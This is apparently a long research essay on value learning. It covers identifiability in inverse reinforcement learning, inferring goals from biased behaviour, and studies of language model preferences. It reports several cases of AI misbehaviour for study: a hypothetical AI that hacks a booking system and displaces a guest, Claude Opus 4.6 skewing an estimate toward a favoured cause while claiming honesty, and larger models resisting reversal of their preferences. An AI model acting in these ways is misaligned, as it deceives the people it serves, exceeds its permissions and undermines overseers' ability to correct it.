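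A doctor who tests a patient's blood for an infection also needs a likelihood, such as a 95% chance of a positive result if the patient is infected. The doctor can check this figure on patients whose infection other methods have confirmed. But nobody has a similar group of people whose goals are known independently of what they say and do.

The assistant can still make predictions about the buyer, and some may fail. If the buyer starts choosing B, "wants speed and knows the cars" and "wants safety and has mixed up the cars" both become less likely to the same degree, because they predict the same purchases. The assistant could ask what the buyer believes about the cars, but it would then have to assume something about how people's answers relate to their beliefs.

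Scientists also face rival theories that fit the same data. If two theories of a bridge predict the same effect for every possible load, an engineer can safely use either. The assistant is worse off because its two hypotheses predict the same behavior from the buyer but differ on which car it should buy for them.

### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in 2000. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) credit them with recognising that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour, since no act is then better than another. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng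 and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This selects one reward function, but the behaviour doesn't support it over the others that fit.

Less trivial reward functions can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a driver can reach the city directly, or one step later through a village. Arriving is worth 10 points, and rewards one step later count for 0.9 as much. The direct road is worth 10 and the village road 9, so the driver takes the direct road. Now add 0.9K points for entering the village and subtract K points for leaving it. The loss comes one step after the gain, so it counts for 0.9K and cancels the gain. The village road is still worth 9, and the driver behaves the same way however large K is.

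This kind of change is called potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, in a standard model of slightly random choice, behaviour determines the reward function only up to such changes. No method of analysing the data can narrow down the reward function any further without additional assumptions.

The added points are harmless as long as the AI discounts later rewards exactly as the driver does. Suppose it has learned a reward function with K = 4,000 but multiplies rewards one step later by 0.89 instead of 0.9. The village road is then worth 0.9 × 4,000 + 0.89 × (10 − 4,000) = 48.9, so the AI takes the village road.

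Chance creates a similar problem. Suppose a road gets the driver to work early half the time and late the other half. Rewards of 10 for early and 0 for late average 5, but so do rewards of 0 and 10, or 1,000 and −990. In a second town, where the same kind of road is early 90% of the time, its average reward under these three reward functions is 9, 1 and 801. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that if the odds change in enough situations, what an AI has learned may place almost no limit on the rewards in the new environment. This result requires that rewards can depend on what happens after an act, as they do in the example.

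Watching the driver in both towns would help. If the driver's choices show that the road is worth 5 in the first town and 9 in the second, then early must be worth 10 and late 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that data from sufficiently varied environments can make a learned reward function work in new environments, even if other reward functions also fit the data.

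Skalse and colleagues also compare other kinds of evidence. They assume unlimited data and a single, known environment.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Which acts are best in each situation | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same acts best |
| Behaviour with random slips of a known form | Potential shaping, and moving reward between chance outcomes |
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, without slips | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
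| The same comparisons, with random slips of a known form | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| Choices between lotteries over whole histories | The scale, some potential shaping, and the rewards for events that can't be reached |

Comparisons are more informative when people sometimes slip and pick the worse option. Someone who never slips will always choose an option worth 10, whether the alternative is worth 6 or 9. In the usual model of slips, a person picks the better option 73% of the time if it is better by one point and 88% of the time if it is better by two, so the AI can infer the size of the gap from how often the person picks each option. This works only if people slip in exactly the way the model assumes. If they waver because they are bored or have two conflicting goals, the AI will wrongly conclude that the options are close in value.

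An AI that only needs to find the best actions in the environment where it learned can use almost any of these kinds of evidence. The main exception is comparisons made without mistakes, because the order of someone's preferences doesn't reveal which gambles they would accept.

### Telling a goal from a bias

All these results assume that the AI knows how people turn their goals into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner can be perfectly rational, forgetful, biased or even less rational. The AI sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

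Several different pairs explain why a buyer always chooses the sports car:

- The buyer wants speed and chooses well.
- The buyer hates speed and always makes the worst possible choice.
- The buyer wants nothing and chooses sports cars from fixed habit.
- The buyer enjoys the act of choosing a sports car, and always does whatever is most enjoyable at that moment.

The second explanation comes from the first by reversing both the goal and the planner. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R), so the two reversals cancel. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Watching the buyer in more environments doesn't help, since each pair can fit the behaviour in all of them.

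The argument can also be put in terms of the likelihood. If π is the observed behaviour, then

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

This quantity cannot be calculated until someone supplies P(p), the credence in each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

An AI that can't rule out any reward function can't protect itself from serious mistakes. Suppose it must choose between two acts, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it picks one, it may get 2 points less than it could have. If it tosses a coin, its worst expected loss is 1 point, and no other policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general theorem, which shows that for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

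When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists often prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the hater of speed who always chooses badly is almost as simple as the lover of speed who chooses well, because a few extra instructions can reverse both the planner and the reward function. The habit explanation is also very simple, because its planner is little more than a record of the behaviour. No planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be much simpler than that, because a short program can compute the behaviour from any such pair.

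A realistic account of the buyer would be longer, because it would have to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone doesn't determine such details, but they call this part of their case a conjecture. They also have to exclude contrived programming languages in which the realistic account is very short.

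Asking people which of their choices are irrational doesn't give a stable answer either. Researchers have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in different ways. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which gambles were rational after hearing an argument. Yet people judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour.

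Looking inside the brain would provide more data, but someone would still have to decide how to interpret it, as a commenter on the post *What is ambitious value learning?* points out. A scan may show that two processes are competing without showing which is the goal and which is the bias.

### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Designers can give an AI a model of how people choose, but the model will usually be only roughly right. Skalse and Abate work out how much error the standard models tolerate. A model in which people always choose optimally tolerates none. For example, if a person made a single mistake, that choice would have zero probability under their true goal, so the AI would rule that goal out.

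A model in which people make random slips is better. If the AI has to rank every possible course of action correctly, the designers can be wrong only about how often people slip. If it only has to find the best course, the designers can be wrong about much more, as long as people try each one at least occasionally and choose the best one more often than any other.

Skalse and Abate also measure how far the learned reward function can be from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI is wrong about how people discount the future, the distance can reach at least 0.5, about the distance between two unrelated reward functions. This can happen however small the mistake is, because K in the driver example can be arbitrarily large. The mistake is also common, since most models assume that people discount at a constant rate, while psychologists find that "hyperbolic" discounting, in which the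 rate falls with the delay, describes people better.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse the preference an AI infers. Suppose someone thinks A is better than B by only 0.01 points and chooses A 50.25% of the time. If the AI estimates the figure at 49.75%, it will conclude that the person prefers B. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof uses reward functions very close to indifference, like this one, and that it may be reasonable to exclude them. Their theorems describe what can go wrong but don't estimate how often it does. Skalse and Abate also cite an experiment in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them.

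The same problem takes other forms in real data. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that a learned reward function can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If a commuter takes a slow bus because he doesn't know about the train, a model that assumes he does know will assign him a preference for buses.

Doctors may likewise respond to things they see at the bedside that aren't in the patient's record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much the decision-makers may have seen that is missing from the data, and tests it on navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records.

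People also change their behaviour as they learn. A newcomer to a city may try three routes to work in a week without changing goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. It makes some assumptions about the person, but they are weaker than assuming that the person's choices are already close to the best.

### What evaluators believe

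People who rate an AI's work may not know what it did. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagines a user asking an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces another guest's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up.

Some researchers propose modelling evaluators' beliefs as well as their values. Suppose a booking is worth *a* points and displacing another guest is worth *b* points. If the evaluators never consider that the AI might displace anyone, they will rate each booking the same way whether *b* is 0 or −100, so no number of ratings is enough to infer *b*.

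Now suppose they can see when a restaurant was full, and think that a booking there has a 20% chance of having displaced someone. They rate a booking at 10 if the restaurant had free tables and at 7 if it was full. An AI that knows what they believe can solve

a = 10 and a + 0.2b = 7

and find that b = −15. A booking that displaces someone is therefore worth −5, and the AI shouldn't make it. But an AI that assumes the evaluators know everything will take the drop of 3 points as the whole value of b. It will value the same booking at 7 and make it.

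More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs vary enough to provide a separate equation for each unknown value. It remains if some outcome never enters their beliefs, or if they always expect it to occur with another. Any remaining ambiguity is harmless if the AI will never face a choice that depends on which of the possible goals is correct.

But the AI also has to know what the evaluators believe. In the example, the ratings show only that the believed chance multiplied by b is −3, so a 60% chance and b = −5 fit as well as a 20% chance and b = −15. An AI that doesn't know the evaluators' beliefs has the same problem as one that doesn't know the car buyer's planner.

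Evaluators may also reward something they value only as a means. A person looking forward to a beach holiday might rate arriving at the airport highly. If the AI treats the airport as a final goal, it may keep taking the person back there.

### Missing candidates and self-confirming choices

A learner can become certain of the wrong goal if the right one isn't among its candidates. Suppose an AI considers only speed and safety as possible goals, but a buyer cares only about fuel costs. Across 20 pairs of cars, the buyer always picks the one that uses less fuel, which is the safer car 12 times and the faster car 8 times. The AI assumes that people choose the car that suits their goal 90% of the time, so each choice of the safer car multiplies the odds in favour of safety by 9, and each choice of the faster car divides them by 9. The final odds are 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1 for safety.

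The data do give a reason for doubt. Someone who cared about safety would choose the safer car about 18 times on average, and would choose it 12 times or fewer in only about 1 in 2,400 such series. But Bayesian updating only compares the candidate goals with each other, so the designers have to add a separate check on whether even the best one fits. Adding "some other goal" to the list isn't enough, because the AI can't predict what a buyer with that goal would do or how well each car would meet it.

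An agent that treats its own choices as evidence can become certain without learning anything. Suppose a buyer with a credence of 0.5 in each goal tosses a coin to choose between A and B, and buys A. Reasoning that people act on their real goal 90% of the time, the buyer raises the credence in speed to 0.9. At the next choice, A looks much better than B, so the buyer chooses A again, and the credence rises to about 0.988. After a third choice it is about 0.999. If the coin had landed the other way, the buyer would have become just as certain of safety.

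The mistake is again in the likelihood. The coin determined the first choice, and the buyer's own credences determined the next two. Each choice was therefore equally probable whether the right goal was safety or speed, and should have left the credences unchanged. Armstrong's rule against predictable shifts in credence would forbid this way of updating, because the buyer can tell in advance that choosing A will raise the credence in speed.

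A person's choice can be evidence of what they want if a hidden preference helped cause it. A buyer who picks A on impulse, for example, may learn something about their own preferences. But if an AI recommends A and the buyer accepts only because they trust the AI, the AI shouldn't count the purchase as evidence that its recommendation was right.

### Adding assumptions and evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think value learning is hopeless. They recommend adding a few "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and learning the rest from data. Stating these assumptions openly lets other people dispute them, though it doesn't make them true.

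In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah explains that an AI needs some such assumption to do better than people, and not just imitate them, because it has to know which parts of human behaviour are mistakes. One commenter suggested relying first on what people say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this better than most models of human error, but pointed out that it too could be wrong. For example, people may say they want no AI to influence their values when they would be better off listening to its arguments. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about some of what he wanted. Shah replied that the AI might still come close enough to the right utility function for the future to go very well.

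Designers can also combine several kinds of evidence. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. But they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same, so observing people in different environments may help more.

An agent can also find evidence about its goal in how people have already shaped the world. Dragan describes a robot that has to clean a room containing a carefully built house of cards. The robot could infer from the intact house that someone cares about it. Today it could also get this information from a language model. Dragan considers it promising but unreliable to use models to find out what people want. In one of her examples, a model reversed its answer to a moral question when the prompt asked for an explanation as well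 as a yes or no.

### When several goals support the same act

An AI doesn't always need to identify a single goal. In the discussion of *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, Shah points out that a household robot doesn't have to find the best cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly. If the same act is best under every goal that fits the evidence, the remaining doubt doesn't affect what the AI should do.

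*IR³* (2026) relies on a similar point. It tries to reconstruct the reward function behind a language model's training by comparing the probabilities of its answers before and after training. If training makes one answer to a question four times as likely and another half as likely, the first must have earned more reward. Adding the same number of points to the reward for every answer to that question would not affect these changes, so the method aims for a reward function that explains how training changed the model's behaviour, which need not be the one true function.

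*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers cases where several reward functions remain equally plausible. One cautious rule is to choose the act whose worst score is highest. If the candidates are speed and safety, this rule selects the compromise car C, which scores 6 on both, while A and B could each score 0. But the rule works only if the scores are on a common scale. It also can't separate the acts if the AI can't rule out any reward function, because every act then has an equally bad worst case.

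Averaging shows how little the AI may need to assume. Suppose it gives credence c to a reward function R and 1 − c to its opposite, −R. The average is

c · R + (1 − c) · (−R) = (2c − 1) · R

If c is exactly 0.5, every act scores zero, but if c is even slightly higher, the acts rank exactly as they do under R. The AI therefore only has to find it more likely that the buyer wants speed and chooses well than that the buyer hates speed and always chooses badly, without having to rule out the second. Almost everyone would accept that comparison. It doesn't settle subtler questions, such as whether someone who works late every night is ambitious or afraid of being fired. People disagree about such cases, and the two explanations may support different advice.

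### Learning values without a right answer

The post *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) questions whether there is one correct set of values for an AI to learn. Small changes in a situation can change which value people think should guide them. For example, leaving a party early is usually fine, but perhaps not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. The post looks at methods that don't assume a fixed right answer.

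Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms study how people settle on conventions. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last cookie. Alice thinks it matters three times as much to her as to Bob, while Bob thinks it matters only half as much to her as to him. They take turns moving their estimates closer together until they agree. If they agree that it matters 1.2 times as much to Alice as to Bob, Alice gets the cookie. If they agree on 0.8 times, Bob does. Neither result is the true one, and it could have been different if either of them had been a little more stubborn. The post objects that such a convention might be bad for everyone else, as when two people agree to rob a bank.

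Pettigrew's method of averaging over past, present and future selves is another option, but a person who expected to become authoritarian would have to give that future self some weight.

The post favours a proposal by Abram Demski that uses "quantilizers", systems that choose at random from, say, the best 5% of options instead of always taking the top one. People first specify several groups of question-answering systems that they consider safe, with a way of ranking the members of each group. Highly ranked systems then propose new groups and rankings, which are applied to one another's proposals, and the process repeats until the groups stop changing. People could resume the process later if their values changed.

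These methods don't require identifying one true goal, but their results depend on where they start and on the rules they follow. Demski's process may stop changing because its systems have become wiser, or because they all share a mistake that the original ranking didn't catch. To tell the difference, people would need a way to judge the result independently of the process.

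## Whether people and language models have a settled goal to find

A value learner can't find a goal that doesn't exist, however much evidence it has. If a person forms a preference only when someone asks about it, their answers may depend more on the question than on any existing preference. Experimenters can test for a settled goal indirectly, because someone who has one should give compatible answers to differently worded questions, and those answers should help predict what they do.

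### Preferences that people discover or construct

The economist Charles Plott proposed that people have stable preferences but don't know them at first. According to his "discovered preference hypothesis", people choose partly on impulse in unfamiliar situations and become more consistent as they practise and see the results. This resembles Millgram's practical induction, except that Plott thinks experience reveals a preference the person already had. If he is right, a value learner should give more weight to experienced choices than to first attempts.

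Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec drew a different conclusion from the experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Participants still offered more for the better of two similar goods, a pattern the researchers called "coherent arbitrariness". Someone might start from an arbitrary price of $10 for an ordinary wine and then sensibly offer $15 for a better one, while someone else starts at $30 and offers $40. Both have orderly preferences even though they had no price in mind beforehand.

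This makes Plott's hypothesis hard to test. Practice often makes people more consistent, as he expected, but they would also become more consistent if they stuck to an arbitrary starting price. People who trade repeatedly may also copy the prices they see around them.

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Because of this "choice blindness", a value learner that relies on people's explanations could infer the wrong preferences. The experiment doesn't show that people had no preference when they chose, because they may have had one and then forgotten it or trusted the experimenter.

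These experiments concern small purchases and quick judgments, so they reveal little about final goals. A parent may have no fixed price in mind for a bottle of wine but firmly want to keep a child safe. A shopper who doesn't know what an item usually costs may also treat a strange price as information, which changes their belief about the market rather than their goal. But the results weaken the case for treating every choice as a sign of a deeper goal.

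Research on circular preferences suggests that people are more consistent when more is at stake. According to a summary in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), people sometimes have circular preferences, but mostly when the options are almost equally good. Serious violations are rare once researchers allow for random errors.

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

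Researchers can question a language model thousands of times, which they can't easily do with a person. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of them to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The fitted utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ_x, with variance σ_x². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

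P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the result of the division into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, about 84% for 1 and about 98% for 2.

The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair.

Avoiding circular preferences is a weak test by itself, because a model that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would pass. But Mazeika and colleagues also found two results that such a rule would not explain. Larger models valued a lottery at close to the average value of its prizes. And when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

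Their most disturbing finding was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They estimated such rates by fitting a curve, U(N) = a · ln N + b, to the value of saving N lives in each country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate between them is

N₁ / N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁) / a)

The rate therefore depends heavily on a, which measures how strongly the numbers affect the model's choices. A rate of ten to one requires the two values of b to differ by 2.3 if a is 1, but only by 0.23 if a is 0.1. So a model whose choices depend little on the numbers and slightly favour one country could appear to value that country's people ten times as much.

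*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests whether a model's apparent preferences come from being forced to choose. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a rating scale. When the scale had four points and no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth point meaning "no preference", it chose that point in every comparison.

The second result doesn't prove that the model values all lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues had already pointed out that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. But a forced choice can hide an inability to rank the options, as it did with the car buyer, or a habit of breaking ties in one direction.

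### Models that rarely admit indecision

The same problem arises with medical choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) presented models with 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. They gave each model the full set 60 times and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier experiment.

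People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. The eight models in this comparison did so in 0.24% to 6.19% of theirs (2 to 52 answers out of 840). In another experiment, both people and models could express indecision, for example by tossing a coin, and people did so much more often. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but didn't fully reproduce the human pattern.

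The 17.31% measures disagreement between people, each of whom may have been quite certain, while the model figures come from asking one system the same questions repeatedly. A fairer comparison would ask one person the same questions 60 times. The coin-toss option gives better evidence about individual indecision, though someone may choose it because they think a lottery is fair.

The models' firmness also doesn't show that they have settled values. Some models favoured the patient with more dependents when the patients were otherwise alike, but departed from people's choices when the patients also differed in age and drinking habits. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

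### What happens when one option improves

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle to test whether the rankings from *Utility Engineering* extend to new cases. They took 100 of its outcomes and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, which gave 100 "ladders" of seven steps. Models then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model should never be less likely to choose a higher step than a lower one over the same alternative.

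Across 16 model configurations, the choices followed this rule 59.5% of the time on average. The models did understand the ladders, since they picked the better of two steps about 97% of the time when comparing them directly.

The test is strict because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps up had an independent 92% chance of staying in order, the whole ladder would stay in order only about 61% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues also found that the closest curve without dips fitted the models' choices well. The models generally preferred better outcomes but ranked enough nearby outcomes in the wrong order to fail the test.

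Larger models weren't always more consistent, contrary to what one would expect from the results of Mazeika and colleagues. Letting a model reason before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Ladders in order, without reasoning | Ladders in order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model; one version of GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

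The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and best on saving lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this is because people disagree more about religion and personal freedom, so the training data conflict. Incomplete preferences might produce a similar pattern, since if a model doesn't rank two outcomes, slightly improving one may not change which it picks.

### How wording changes a moral judgment

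van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether models judge the same events in the same way when the wording changes. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models decided whether the fault lay with the writer, the other party, both or neither, or said that they couldn't tell. Another model rewrote the posts while keeping the moral conflict the same.

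Trivial changes to a post, such as a different location or one irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of the original posts. Changing the point of view, for example from "I" to "the main person", changed 24.3% of them. Adding a sentence in which the writer denied doing anything wrong often led the models to assign the writer more blame.

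The instructions affected the verdict even more. The researchers tested three methods on 1,200 original and rewritten posts: asking for an explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to a separate system message, and giving no instructions at all. All three produced the same verdict in only 35.7% of cases.

That figure probably exaggerates the instability. When a model gave free-form advice, a second model had to turn it into a verdict, and two people who did the same task agreed only 66.1% of the time. The sample also had equal numbers of each main verdict, so it included many of the least stable cases, those where nobody was at fault. And a change of narrator can matter morally, since a listener may reasonably allow for the narrator's bias.

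Ford and colleagues avoided such ambiguity by asking about money. They gave six models a description of what a user wanted and asked how much the user would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. For example, if a model estimates that the user would pay $300 for one room and $250 for another, and both cost $200, it should also estimate that the first room's price would have to rise by $50 to make the two equally attractive. The models' answers to the two kinds of question were so inconsistent that no single set of dollar values could fit both.

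The inconsistency was in the models' guesses about the users' preferences, so the preferences themselves may well have been consistent. But a value learner that used a language model to infer what someone wants could get a different utility function from each type of question.

### Whether models act on the preferences they state

A model that ranks outcomes consistently might still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and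 others low.

Three other models judged 8,400 pairs of results without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models being judged were capable of better work. When told that the competition was important and that they had to perform well, they produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Work done for harmful outcomes won only 40.5% of the time against work done for no stated outcome.

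So the models responded to the consequences stated in the prompt, but not to the finer differences in their own rankings. This doesn't show that they have no goals, since many people would rather help one charity than another but wouldn't write a better essay to help the one they prefer.

Other researchers have found preferences that do affect models' work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one case, an answer under 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

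In an exploratory experiment, the same researchers found that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with the competition result. One difference is that the transfer helped the recipient directly, while a good essay helped only if it won and the sponsor paid. Betley and colleagues don't assume that a model pursues such values in every situation.

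Preferences can also look different in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when they answered the questions than when they played. A learner that used only the answers would overestimate both concerns.

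### Asking a model what its goals are

It would be simpler to ask a model what it wants and what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models predicted their own behaviour in nine evaluations, on matters such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The paper then measured how well these predictions tracked differences in behaviour between situations, using a correlation where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship.

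| What the researchers asked | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |

The models described themselves no more accurately than they described AI in general. They also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic AI agent. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before the training.

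Models can report their preferences more accurately when training has given them definite ones. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had random preferences about five features of a product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The model saw only examples of the right choices, not the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how much each feature mattered.

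The model learned to make the intended choices well before it could accurately describe the preferences behind them. Early in training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models in the same family also learned to make the choices but not to describe them.

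A model may report its preferences accurately without introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment of this kind, in which the correlations were 0.54 and 0.50. The paper points out that the model might have learned a fact about its preferences during training and then recalled it, without examining how it made its choices.

Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one gave accurate reports. For every model, the researchers measured which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Accurate reports therefore seem to draw partly on the same information as the choices.

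The researchers had instilled these simple preferences, which belonged to fictional characters. The result shows that a model can sometimes report a definite preference if it has one. It doesn't establish that a model has any such preference of its own, and the lack of one may be one reason the self-predictions in *Strangers to Themselves* did so badly.

### Whether a capable agent must have a fixed goal

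An agent with no settled goal might acquire one as it becomes more capable. Omohundro argued that an AI able to improve itself would want to make its goals explicit, since later modifications might not preserve goals that were only implicit in its program. Critics replied that this assumes the AI is built around goals, and that chess programs play better than any human but never try to work out or protect their goals. Omohundro's defenders answered that his argument concerns general intelligence, and that chess programs are too narrow to be counterexamples.

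The forum post *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, by nostalgebraist, raises the same doubt about later work on AI risk. Much of that work assumes that an advanced AI will have one unchanging final goal that governs when and how it uses all its abilities. Nostalgebraist calls this structure a "wrapper". An AI's skill at chess or planning comes from routines inside the wrapper, so the wrapper doesn't explain why the AI is capable. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, and they often accept changes in their goals. An AI without a wrapper might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion.

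Some people who expect AIs to have fixed goals accept that an AI may start without them. They think its goals will become more stable because an agent with shifting goals wastes effort. If Alice turned into a werewolf at every full moon, for example, the werewolf might undo whatever Alice had done since the last one. Each would like to stop the other, but both might prefer a permanent compromise to endless conflict. Both would then have a reason to make the agent's goals stable, even though they disagree about which goals those should be.

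This argument works best when the agent's goals conflict sharply and each version of the agent can bind the others, but many changes in human goals are less dramatic. Someone who loses interest in the violin and takes up fencing may not mind that their earlier self would have disapproved. A later reviewer of nostalgebraist's post accepts that some systems could develop a fixed goal, but expects any general pull towards one to be tiny compared with the effect of the goals people give an AI. However, instrumental convergence could lead even an agent with no fixed goal to seek resources.

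Part of the dispute may come from treating a goal as something an agent either has or lacks. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat it as a matter of degree. They measure how much better one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, with some level of skill, than by assuming that it acts at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is

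0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The score depends on which utility functions one considers. Suppose a mouse seeks cheese on odd days and avoids it on even days. The mouse scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, but 0.69 for the goal "cheese on odd days, no cheese on even days". One can therefore describe a changing goal as a fixed one, as with the agent that makes cups until 2025 and paperclips afterwards. The practical question is whether the agent would resist someone who tried to change its schedule.

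Mazeika and colleagues have the most direct evidence on that question. The choices they gave models included outcomes in which the model's preferences would later reverse, and larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. This fits the prediction that capable agents will protect their goals. But the result again concerns stated choices, and Zhou and Ackerman found that such choices may not motivate a model to act. Consistency also did not rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 models.

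The human experiments give nostalgebraist some support, because people manage complicated lives even though arbitrary numbers can influence what they will pay. But a person can have a stable final goal even if the amount they will pay for something is unstable. The experiments on models test consistency between answers more than stability over time, and a model that is consistent today can have different goals after its next round of training. None of these experiments follows an agent that can rewrite itself over a long period, which is the case the two sides disagree about.

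## Whether doubt about the goal makes an agent ask and defer

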